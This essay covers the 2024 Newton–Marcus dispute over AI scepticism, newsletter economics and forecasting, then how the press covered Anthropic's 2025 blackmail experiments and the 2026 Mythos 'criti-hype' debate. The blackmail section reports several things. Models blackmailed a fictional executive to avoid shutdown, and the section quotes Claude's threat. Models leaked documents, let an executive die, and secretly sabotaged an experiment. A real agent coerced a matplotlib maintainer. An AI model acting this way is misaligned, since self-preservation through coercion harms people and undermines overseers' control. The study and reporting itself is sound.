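Newton's evidence that AI was real included ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. The other camp, as he described it, argues that language models can't become superintelligent because they only predict text. It also argues that making them larger brings diminishing gains, and that the investment will probably never pay off because this problem may never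 be solved. Newton replied that these critics focused on what AI did worst while engineers improved what it did best. He called the comfort phony because people who expect AI to disappear have no reason to prepare for its harms.

The strongest reply was that Newton had lumped together several kinds of sceptic with different beliefs. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024) described about nine groups, including cognitive scientists who doubt that language models reason as people do, teachers who worry that students will use AI to avoid thinking, and scholars who object to the power of AI companies. Riley, a friend of Marcus, pointed out that teachers would have nothing to worry about if AI were fake. Only one group came close to Newton's description, and it included the newsletter writer Ed Zitron and the website Pivot to AI. When Riley asked Newton to name sceptics other than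 Marcus, he named only those two.

The merger also hid Marcus's objection, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that an AI system can be stupid and dangerous at once. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, gave the example of ShotSpotter, which sells police a system for locating gunfire. In 2012 the *New York Times* assumed that the system worked and reported on whether it threatened privacy. In 2024 the newspaper reported an audit finding that it wasted officers' time. For Karpf, the danger was that police forces had bought a tool that made too many errors, and doubting AI's abilities does not ease that fear.

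Edward Ongweso, another technology writer, complained in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (2024) that Newton relied on stories about consumer behaviour and ignored the companies' finances. That is a fair criticism of the user numbers, which show that people want a product but not that anyone can supply it at a profit.

Newton was right that AI would become much more capable, but his two camps were a poor description of his opponents. He conceded in the essay that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". Karpf admitted that a search of his Bluesky posts would surely turn up some version of that line as a joke, but his longer essays were more careful. A reader who had seen only the jokes would have thought Newton's description accurate, so part of the dispute may come from which of a sceptic's writings people see.

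The quarrel also gave all three writers something to publish. Marcus wrote two replies within about a week. Newton put his follow-up, *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*, behind a paywall, and Zitron was still attacking the original essay the following March.

### What a newsletter earns

The median paid newsletter on the platform Beehiiv costs $10 a month or $100 a year, unchanged since 2024. Digital Content Next's *What paid newsletter economics reveal about subscriber value* (2026) reports these prices from Beehiiv's analysis of more than 2,500 newsletters.

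Estimates of the share of readers who pay vary widely. Kalau (2026), in *beehiiv's 2026 benchmark data shows a median newsletter converts well under one*, reports that the median newsletter on Beehiiv turns 0.62% of its free subscribers into paying ones, while the top tenth in categories such as investing reach 18% to 30%. Kalau adds that Substack has published no comparable figure, but Substack says in its guide for writers that it tends to see 5% to 10%. Substack doesn't say which newsletters that range covers, and it has an interest in encouraging people to start one. Owens, in *What's a realistic conversion rate for paid newsletters?*, quotes Newton recalling that he was told to expect about 10% when he launched with 24,000 free readers.

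Substack keeps 10% of each payment. The payment company Stripe takes another 2.9% plus 30 cents, and 0.7% for handling recurring bills, according to the software vendor Ruzuku. From a $10 monthly payment, the writer therefore keeps

$10.00 − $1.00 − $0.29 − $0.30 − $0.07 = $8.34

or $100.08 a year. For a writer with 20,000 free readers, annual income before tax depends on the share who pay:

| Share who pay | Paying subscribers | Annual income after fees |
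|---|---|---|
| 0.62% (Beehiiv's median) | 124 | $12,410 |
| 5% (low end of Substack's range) | 1,000 | $100,080 |
| 10% (high end of Substack's range) | 2,000 | $200,160 |

The first row is only a rough guide because it applies Substack's fees to Beehiiv's median. Even so, 876 more paying readers out of 20,000 make the difference between pocket money and a good salary. A writer in the second row depends on one reader in twenty for income, and the opinions of the other nineteen matter much less.

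A few writers earn far more. In June 2025, Substack's chief executive said that "more than 50 people" made over $1 million a year there (Kalau, 2026, *More than 50 newsletters on Substack are now earning over a million*). Growth has since slowed. Substack has announced no new milestone since it reached five million paid subscriptions in March 2025 (Johnson, 2026, *Why everyone in media is freaking out about Substack*). Newton (2026), in *Was 2026 'peak newsletter'?*, thinks the rewards for the stars are as big as ever, but that newcomers find it harder to gain momentum.

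### Why a clear position sells

Substack tells writers that subscribers pay for continuing access to a writer's "unique worldview, expertise, and style", not for a single piece of information. News of a new AI model is free everywhere, so it's hard to charge for, and AI agents may be making it even harder. Newton quotes Peter Yang, who makes AI tutorials, as saying that he would rather have his agent read any newsletter that is purely news or advice. An agent can summarise what Zitron thinks of OpenAI's accounts, but many of his subscribers presumably want to read him being angry about them.

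A newsletter with a clear position is also easier to recommend. A reader can tell a friend "he explains why AI is a bubble," and the friend knows what to expect. "She thinks it's useful for some tasks and changes her mind every few months" is a less appealing recommendation, even if it describes a better analyst.

In an essay for Every, Armstrong says that he reviewed his own articles in 2022 and found no relationship between how accurate they were and how widely they spread. Some of his best analyses "barely got read", and he concluded that an article spread because of "my ability to sound smart, not being smart". He also says that Every would have a bigger business if it had chosen either reckless optimism or constant negativity.

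That last claim is convenient for Armstrong because it attributes the company's small size to its integrity, and he gives no figures to support it. Every's middle position has conflicts of interest too. A colleague invested in a startup while Armstrong was writing a profile of it. Armstrong says they had never discussed it and that he would disclose the investment.

Someone who has studied neural networks for thirty years ought to have a settled opinion. This becomes a problem when the evidence changes and subscribers still want the old opinion, so it helps to look at what well-known sceptics predicted.

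### The records of Marcus and Zitron

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016, is unusual in having published a list of his predictions. He scored them himself in December 2024 in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*. The table adds three predictions that he left off the list and accounts for later events where they affect the result.

| Date | Prediction | Result |
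|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Neural networks will have trouble with abstract reasoning and unusual cases | Partly right: Apple's researchers found such failures in 2025, but AI proved famous conjectures in 2026 |
| 2016 | Driverless cars will keep meeting situations they can't handle | Right up to December 2024, by his account |
| 2022 | Chatbots will contribute to deaths, including suicides | Right: by his account, this began in 2023 |
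| 2022 | Adding data and computing power will stop bringing reliable gains | Mixed |
| 2023 | Generative AI "could come to a fairly swift end", at least at its valuations then | Had not happened by late 2026 |
| February 2024 | Sora, OpenAI's video generator, will have trouble keeping track of objects | Right for the version released that December |
| 2024 | Generative AI "will soon flame out" | Wrong |
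| December 2024 | Progress may slow for about five years | Wrong so far |

Marcus also says that seven economic predictions from March 2024 had all "held strong" nine months later. He admits one miss, which is that he had not expected AI to do so well so soon on Winograd schemas, sentences where a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

The prediction about scaling is the hardest to judge. By late 2024, the heads of Microsoft and Google were saying that the field would need new breakthroughs, and OpenAI was promoting its reasoning model o1 while its next large model was delayed. Karpf concluded that Marcus had been right. Companies did need more than larger models, but they found other ways to improve their models very quickly, as the growth in METR's time horizons shows. Anyone who concluded from Marcus's posts that AI was about to stall would have been badly unprepared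 for that progress.

Newton also charged that Marcus had mocked GPT-2 and GPT-3 for mistakes on questions that GPT-4 then got right. Marcus answered that companies train new models on the published examples, so the models still fail on slight variations. That could be true of individual questions, but it can't explain the mathematical proofs of 2026, since nobody had published those for a model to learn from.

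Fewer of Zitron's claims can be checked, because they are mostly about money and often have no deadline. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (Zitron, 2025), he wrote that everybody in the industry except Nvidia and consultancies was losing money. Marcus credits him with drawing attention to real problems, such as OpenAI's lack of profits. At the end of 2024, OpenAI did not expect to make a profit before 2029. That forecast supports Zitron's description of the industry at the time, but it doesn't show whether or when the industry will collapse.

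In March 2025 Zitron called CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, a "time bomb". He gave no date, so the prediction can never be clearly wrong. His August 2025 article *AI Bubble 2027* names a year, but that year has not begun. It opens with the MIT report's unsupported claim that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". Riley wrote in December 2024 that Zitron's group thought AI might soon be discarded like NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market had collapsed. Two years later, that has not happened. Nobody seems to have published a full scoring of Zitron's forecasts.

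Zitron sells a premium newsletter for $7 a month or $70 a year. He also works as a publicist, mostly for technology companies, including some in AI, according to Longreads (2025), which recommended a *WIRED* profile of him. His attacks on the industry could lose him clients as well as win him subscribers, so his publicity work doesn't show that he is insincere. An extract from the profile says he offers his audience "the seductive promise of some great comeuppance". If people pay for that promise, a bubble that never bursts would disappoint them, but it need not hurt his business as long as they keep expecting it to burst.

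### Who pays for enthusiasm

Promotional newsletters work differently because most of their readers never pay. In a *Financial Times* article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI hype is drowning in slopaganda*, Siddharth Venkataramakrishnan described newsletters and X threads "expressing awe at every press release" to attract advertising money. He kept seeing two of the newsletters, Zain Kahn's Superhuman AI and Rowan Cheung's The Rundown, in advertisements on X. Each claimed more than a million subscribers, while the *Financial Times* had 1.6 million across all its newsletters.

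The Rundown's sponsors included Salesforce, HubSpot, Sana and Writer, according to *The Paid A.I. Hype Guys*, a commentary on the article. HubSpot, Sana and Writer also sponsored Superhuman AI. The Rundown also sells courses for $50 each, or a membership for just under $1,000 a year. Some courses teach tools, such as Gamma and Zapier, whose makers have sponsored the newsletter. A company can therefore pay for a mention and also benefit when readers pay The Rundown to learn its product.

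In a hypothetical example of such a sponsorship, a newsletter has 1,000,000 subscribers, 40% of them open each issue, and a sponsor pays $25 per thousand opens. One issue earns $10,000, and readers pay nothing. At the rates in the earlier table, a Substack writer would need about 1,200 paying subscribers to earn that in a month. The sponsored writer needs many readers who might try a new AI tool, and an issue arguing that most of the tools aren't worth the trouble would make the ad space harder to sell.

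The commentary describes verified X accounts that post long threads of links to AI products, to which dozens of other verified accounts reply. Given how X ranks posts and pays creators, these replies might raise reach and income. Neither the article's published passages nor the commentary reports what the accounts earn. Political groups also pay online creators, but for arguments about regulation rather than posts about products.

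Venkataramakrishnan suggested that the AI companies' support for these promoters means "the emperor has no clothes". That doesn't follow, because companies with good products advertise too. The commentary more carefully allows that the enthusiasm may sometimes be deserved. Neither piece gives any sign that sponsors dictated what the newsletters wrote, and sponsors didn't need to if they could choose newsletters that were already enthusiastic.

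### Did their audiences change them?

Audience capture, a gradual drift towards what paying followers already think, doesn't explain Marcus's basic view well. He says he has been arguing about neural networks in public since 1992, "long before anyone in the public cared about AI". His 1998 warning came almost two decades before Substack newsletters existed.

Marcus's tone may still have hardened. In 2023 he wrote that generative AI "could" come to a swift end, and by 2024 that it "will soon flame out". But a critic picked those two quotations, and reports of slowing progress in 2024 gave Marcus a reason to be more confident. He was quite moderate in his first reply to Newton, where he wrote that AGI would come eventually and that governments should prepare now in case he was wrong about the slowdown. In February 2026, while attacking Shumer's essay, he conceded that something about AI had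 recently changed, which a writer completely captured by sceptical subscribers would probably have left out.

Writers who express doubt can also suffer for it. Marcus describes ridicule from Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and then hate mail from their admirers. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* says that some sceptics have had their careers severely damaged. People under attack may rely more on the readers who support them. Marcus ended his second reply by quoting a friend and subscriber who had praised his "balls of steel". The quote shows the kind of feedback he gets from supporters, but not that it changed his opinions.

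There is too little evidence to judge Zitron's case. He was already at the hostile end of Riley's list in 2024, and a fair test would need to compare that with what he wrote before he had many subscribers. The promotional newsletters look more like examples of selection than capture, since their business depended on enthusiasm and enthusiasts had the most reason to start them.

Newton is the clearest case of a writer adjusting to an audience. In 2023 he asked his readers how he should cover AI, and they told him to make fewer predictions and concentrate on what was happening. The advice was good, and he says he followed it, but a year later he concluded that AI would transform human life.

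Settling the question would take each writer's monthly subscriber numbers and cancellations after posts that readers disliked. The platforms have the cancellation figures but don't publish them. Independent readers could rate old posts for confidence without knowing the dates. University scientists whom Riley places near Marcus, such as Melanie Mitchell and Subbarao Kambhampati, would make a useful comparison because they followed the same research.

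### Bets and scored forecasts

In December 2024 Marcus wrote that he would "bet a lot" on diminishing returns "now or very soon". That bet couldn't be settled, because he didn't specify what would count as a return or when to check. Later that month he agreed to a proper bet with the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage about which of ten listed tasks AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. A bet like this forces both people to agree in advance on what would prove them wrong. Accepting the odds also shows a minimum level of confidence, since someone who risks $100 to win $300 should do so only if they think they have more than a 25% chance of winning.

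Forecasters can get a similar discipline without money by stating probabilities and scoring them later. A common method is the Brier score, where a lower number is better:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A person who says 95% scores 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.9025 if it doesn't, so the score heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 70% chance that AI investment will fall next year. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 95% to sound more impressive, it rises to about 0.27. She gets the best expected score by saying what she believes, but in a newsletter the bolder number might bring in more subscribers.

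This would help with optimists too. Karpf recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton wanted medical schools to stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years, and that Musk has been promising self-driving cars for over a decade. Karpf argues that executives use such forecasts to raise money and don't have to return it if the forecasts are wrong. He therefore gives powerful people less leeway than startup founders with a dream. A bet of a few thousand dollars would hardly restrain someone raising billions, but a public record of missed dates might make investors more careful.

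Scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions. A newsletter writer who picks easy questions can build an excellent record without telling subscribers anything they didn't know.

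## News coverage of Anthropic's blackmail experiment, 2025

The disputes so far were mostly about how much AI can do, but warnings about its dangers also compete for attention. One of the most famous came from Anthropic's own tests. In May 2025, the company reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional office. In June, its researchers found the same behaviour in competitors' models, at rates of up to 96%. The rates were real, but people retelling the story often omitted that the researchers had left the models almost no other way to avoid replacement.

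### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic described the first test in Claude Opus 4's system card, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic told Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It also gave Claude access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair.

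Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values, and it did so more often when they implied that the values differed. The researchers had designed the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

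The June study put 16 models from several companies through a similar test. VentureBeat described the test after interviewing two of the researchers. The model could read and send a company's email. It learned from the messages that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair and that the company would shut the model down at 5 p.m. In the main version, the company's plans also conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model. Claude wrote to Johnson, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

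The table shows how often some of the models attempted blackmail. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, and the last three rates come from Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*. The researchers adapted the test for those three models, so their rates are not strictly comparable with the others.

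| Model | Company | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (adapted test) | Meta | 12% |
| o3 (adapted test) | OpenAI | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted test) | OpenAI | 1% |

Claude's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 86% when the model faced a threat of replacement but no conflict of goals, according to Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened*. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude's rate to 37%.

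In another version, the researchers asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded it was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test. This counts against the idea that Claude was just playing along with a fiction, since it attempted blackmail much less often when it said it had recognised one. But the comparison is not randomised, and a model's statements about its beliefs can be inaccurate. Both rates are also far below 96%, so asking Claude to consider the question seems in itself to have reduced the blackmail.

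### From the report to the headlines

Journalists covered the first test within a day of the model's release. Semafor's headline, *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), included the most important condition, that the blackmail took place in simulations. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, did not mention a test. It was four words longer than Semafor's, so lack of space can't explain the omission. Fortune (2025) called the test "highly contrived" in its article. PC Gamer included the 84% figure in the headline of *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*.

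The June figure replaced the earlier one. Fortune's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) put the highest rate in its headline and wrongly described DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest. Five months later, the television programme *60 Minutes* retold the experiment to a general audience, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

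The table compares how four of these reports treated the conditions in the body of the article.

| Report | Highest rate given | Invented setting | Few alternatives | Difference between "real" and "test" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, May 2025 | None | Kept | Kept | Not yet published |
| Nolan, June 2025 | 96% | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| VentureBeat, June 2025 | 96% | Kept | Only hinted at | Kept |
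| CBS News, November 2025 | None | Kept | Kept | Dropped |

All four reports said that the situation was invented, and three explained that the model had few options. Anyone who read one to the end would have understood the experiment reasonably well. Context was lost mainly in the headlines and when people retold the story months later.

By November 2025, the description of The Diary Of CEO's video podcast *AI Expert* (2025) was advertising a warning by the technology critic Tristan Harris that AI "will blackmail humans", which turned a test result into a prediction about humans in general. In 2026 Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud, said that all the models had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", but the researchers had given the models access to the email. Fortune (2026) wrote that Claude had "blackmailed users" in an experiment, although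 its victims were fictional characters.

A later result lost context in the same way when a short video covered it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers used training to lower a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Hake Hardware's description of the video presented this as a drop on Claude's safety tests that still left "roughly one attempt in five". But the 19% came from an experimental model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had already released, scored close to zero, so the missing context made Claude look worse than it was.

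Huxiu's Chinese essay *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) argues that the story could mislead without anyone lying. The experiment and the 96% figure were real, and headlines and short videos only had to leave out the conditions. This describes most of the coverage well, though Atkins's version added something false. Nobody seems to have measured how many people heard the figure without its conditions.

### Was the test a stunt?

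The investor David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, criticised the study in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said the researchers had changed the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result". In his view, the model was following instructions in a situation where blackmail was "really the only logical result".

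Others had made similar criticisms in 2025. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* said the scenario "bordered on theatrical" and compared it to teaching chess using only checkmate positions. The comparison is poor because the test measured Claude's behavior rather than training it. The article also cited a report that some critics saw Anthropic's safety disclosures as "spin" to make the model seem powerful, a charge repeated in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

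Sacks was roughly right about the prompts. Aengus Lynch, a co-author of the study, wrote of "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude", according to *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*. If researchers try hundreds of prompts and keep those that work, they will get a high blackmail rate, which is weak evidence of how Claude usually behaves. The results for other companies' models are stronger evidence because the prompts were chosen for their effect on Claude. Lynch was "shocked" that the same prompts worked on the other models.

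The claim that Claude was only following instructions is harder to defend. The prompt in the May test nudged Claude by telling it to think about its goals. But in the June study, Claude still attempted blackmail in 37% of runs after the researchers told it not to use personal affairs as leverage.

Defenders of the test argued that it was meant to find out whether a model could behave like this at all. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* compared the work to mapping which situations lead to which actions, and suggested measuring how long it takes people to provoke bad actions. It also overstated the results, saying that every model had a blackmail rate above 80%. Lynch said the researchers were publishing to alert the field before such behaviour appeared in real use. An article in Lawfare went further, treating the findings as support for long-standing warnings about rogue AI.

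The two sides were partly answering different questions. Suppose that companies run an AI agent 100 million times, and that one run in ten million puts it in a situation like the one in Kyle Johnson's office. A model with a 96% blackmail rate would then attempt blackmail in nine or ten of the ten such situations. If only one run in a billion is like that, there will probably be no attempts. Anthropic measured the 96% rate but not how often such situations arise, so critics were right that the rate does not predict how often blackmail will happen. A developer would still want to know about the problem before giving agents more access, as defenders argued.

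A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that "the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers," in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The employee wanted results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk. If that account is right, Anthropic's researchers were also tailoring their work to an audience, before any journalist wrote a headline, and the reward was influence on policy.

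This doesn't mean the results were wrong or the researchers were insincere. A company that only wanted to promote its product would be unlikely to report that its own model had tied for the highest blackmail rate. But the June study did help Anthropic by showing, after a month of stories about Claude, that competitors' models behaved similarly.

On *60 Minutes*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the charge of "safety theater" by saying that people could already verify some of the company's claims and that others would depend on the future.

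### What later research and a real incident showed

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Anthropic had done almost all of Claude 4's safety training in ordinary chats, where the model had no tools. When the model controlled an email account, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. Siddell (2026) blamed "reading too much sci-fi" in the headline of *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, a more entertaining explanation than a gap in training.

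The researchers could reduce blackmail by training a model on scenarios that resembled the test, but this did not improve its behaviour on broader checks. Anthropic used such scenarios for only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *60 Minutes* reported in November 2025 that a retested Claude no longer attempted blackmail. If that model was Sonnet 4.5, the result was less reassuring than it sounded, because Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios resembling the test.

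The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which it advised a person facing an ethical dilemma and explained its reasons. This reduced the misbehaviour as much as the best training on imitation tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and also improved the model's behaviour more widely.

Sacks said that nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild" a year after the study. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest known case. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a contribution from an AI agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This was coercion of a real person, but not blackmail, because the agent published the attack instead of threatening to.

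Lynch and colleagues also found new failures in simulations. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other 11 models, one did so once and the rest never did. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures and had tried some models more than others, so they warn against ranking models by these rates, a warning that would also have suited the 96% blackmail rate.

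### The findings that were harder to tell

The May system card reported a finding arguably more worrying than the blackmail. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever set them up, and would readily help plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic wrote that "many of our most concerning findings were in this category". One cause was that someone had accidentally left a dataset out of the training.

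The BBC's article covered several other findings from the system card but not the one about harmful requests. There was a reasonable case for leaving it out because Anthropic believed it had largely fixed the problem before release, whereas the released model still blackmailed people in the test. But people ask AI systems for help with something harmful much more often than an AI system learns of an affair an hour before its shutdown.

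The June study also found that all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when their goals conflicted with the company's, even when nobody threatened to replace them. That may be more useful than the blackmail rate to a business deciding whether to let an AI agent read its files. VentureBeat reported it well down in its article. In May, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) put blackmail in the headline, although it also reported that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards, largely because the model might help people make nuclear or biological weapons.

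No one appears to have counted how much coverage each finding received, so these comparisons are only suggestive. The most extreme result also didn't always get the headline. In another June scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die, some in up to 94% of runs. Nolan and VentureBeat both reported this but put blackmail in the headline. Anthropic had called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived", and readers may find it easier to imagine an AI system that reads their email than one that controls an alarm in a server room.

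The blackmail story gave journalists a villain, which a story about a missing dataset would not, along with a victim, a percentage and a threatening email to quote. The Free Press Journal's *In Blackmail Mode, AI Threatens Engineers To Reveal Their 'Affairs'* used all of these, describing Claude as going into "villain mode" and being "perhaps worried and insecure". If Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude responded to the prompt as the opening of a drama, the plot that made the experiment easy to retell also helped produce the blackmail.

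## Claude Mythos Preview and the charge that warnings are advertising, 2026

Some critics had already accused Anthropic of publicising its safety results to make Claude look powerful. Many more did so after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to offer it to the public. The company said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and sold access to selected organisations instead. Eight months later, there is enough evidence to check whether Mythos was as capable as Anthropic said, which is separate from whether the warning was good for business.

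### Criti-hype, and the model OpenAI held back in 2019

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. The socialist writer Richard Seymour quotes Vinsel's definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* gives an example from social media. Many people feared that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook to swing the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election. The journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that this fear "supports Facebook's sales pitch", because advertisers would want a platform that could change minds so easily.

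Someone can produce criti-hype in Vinsel's sense without having a bad motive or working for the company. In 2026, people often use the word for warnings by AI companies and their staff, and many also call the warnings a sales technique.

In February 2019, long before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell, critics accused it of using a warning as advertising. The company had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns from its training text. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model for fake news, impersonation or spam, and that it would therefore publish only a much smaller version. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called this a fear-mongering publicity stunt. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, later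 wrote that many machine-learning researchers suspected deliberate hype, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed an attempt to set norms for publishing risky research.

OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. By then, other researchers had replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". One group of partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But when researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the August version scored 6.72, so holding the full model back longer would have achieved little.

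GPT-2 seems to have done much less harm than the publicity suggested, but it fits the advertising theory badly. OpenAI gave the model away. It also called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", which would make poor advertising. The attention may have helped with recruitment, since the post announcing the decision ended by saying that OpenAI was hiring. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the post and later co-founded Anthropic.

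### What Anthropic withheld and what it charged

Mythos first became public through a data leak in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). When Anthropic announced the model in April, it said that Mythos had found thousands of high-severity flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other software in about a month. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes two of the results. One was a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and could crash any machine accepting ordinary internet connections. The other was a chain of Linux bugs that gave the model complete control of a computer. Developers had patched both, but 99% of the flaws remained unpatched, and Anthropic had not reported how many it had validated.

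Anthropic did not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing its "large increase in capabilities" in a system card passage that Trent quotes in *Anthropic's Mythos*. The company instead offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, which was priced at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

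Mythos cost roughly four times as much as Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. But $100 million in credits pays for 800 billion tokens of output. Split equally among about 50 organisations, the credits would have come to $2 million each, so many of them may have paid nothing at first. If Anthropic made money from the warning that spring, it probably did so more through its reputation and valuation than through sales of Mythos.

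Huxiu objected that Anthropic had defined the danger and then charged for access. The price has since fallen, so restricting access evidently didn't keep it high for long. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations now pay $8 and $40 for the much newer Mythos 5.2, 68% less than for Mythos Preview.

On 9 June, just over a week after filing confidentially for a stock-market listing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Behold Mythos!* explained that Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but refuses requests about security, biology and chemistry. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw the release as confirmation that people had panicked over nothing. He wrote that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning, and that two months later Mythos was suddenly "no longer too dangerous to release".

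Anthropic did release the model, but with safeguards meant to block the abilities it had warned about, and it still restricts the version without them. How much this distinction matters depends on how well the safeguards work, which the US government questioned three days after the release.

### The argument, step by step

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Critics had been saying the same about Altman for years. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine called the tactic "business negging", after the trick of insulting someone to attract them. Ingram's *Anthropic's new Mythos model* quotes his joke that Altman had got OpenAI to a $150 billion valuation by saying that nobody should allow it to build its product.

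Written out in full, the accusation has four steps:

1. A warning that an AI system is dangerous makes the system look powerful.
2. A company whose product looks powerful gets more customers or a higher valuation.
3. Companies therefore issue warnings in order to make money.
4. The public should therefore disregard the warnings.

The most thoughtful recent critics don't insist that the warnings are meant as advertising. Seymour argues that a machine able to destroy everyone also looks like a machine worth enormous investment, but he accepts that the Anthropic staff who warned of extinction in September 2026 believe what they say. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) quotes a blunter post on X, in which he called the risk "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game". Serazio (2026) writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings help to sell AI,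 "intentional or not". Ball writes in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that technology companies spent years promoting a myth about their own genius and now seem to believe it.

A warning can make a product look powerful when the danger comes from the same ability that makes the product useful. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report saying that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and calls the AI equivalent "doom trolling". Ford wouldn't sell more trucks that way, because catching fire has nothing to do with carrying a load. But finding a flaw in an operating system takes the same skill whether one wants to repair the flaw or exploit it, so anyone who believed the warning about Mythos had a good reason to want it.

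Extinction warnings are more like the burning truck, because they describe AI systems escaping their owners' control, which no customer wants. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) compares them to an advertisement for a microwave that cooks perfectly but also paralyses the whole family. Serazio would answer that buyers hear only the part about power. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", he writes. Some investors may well think this way, but nobody seems to have tested whether an extinction warning makes people more willing to buy or invest.

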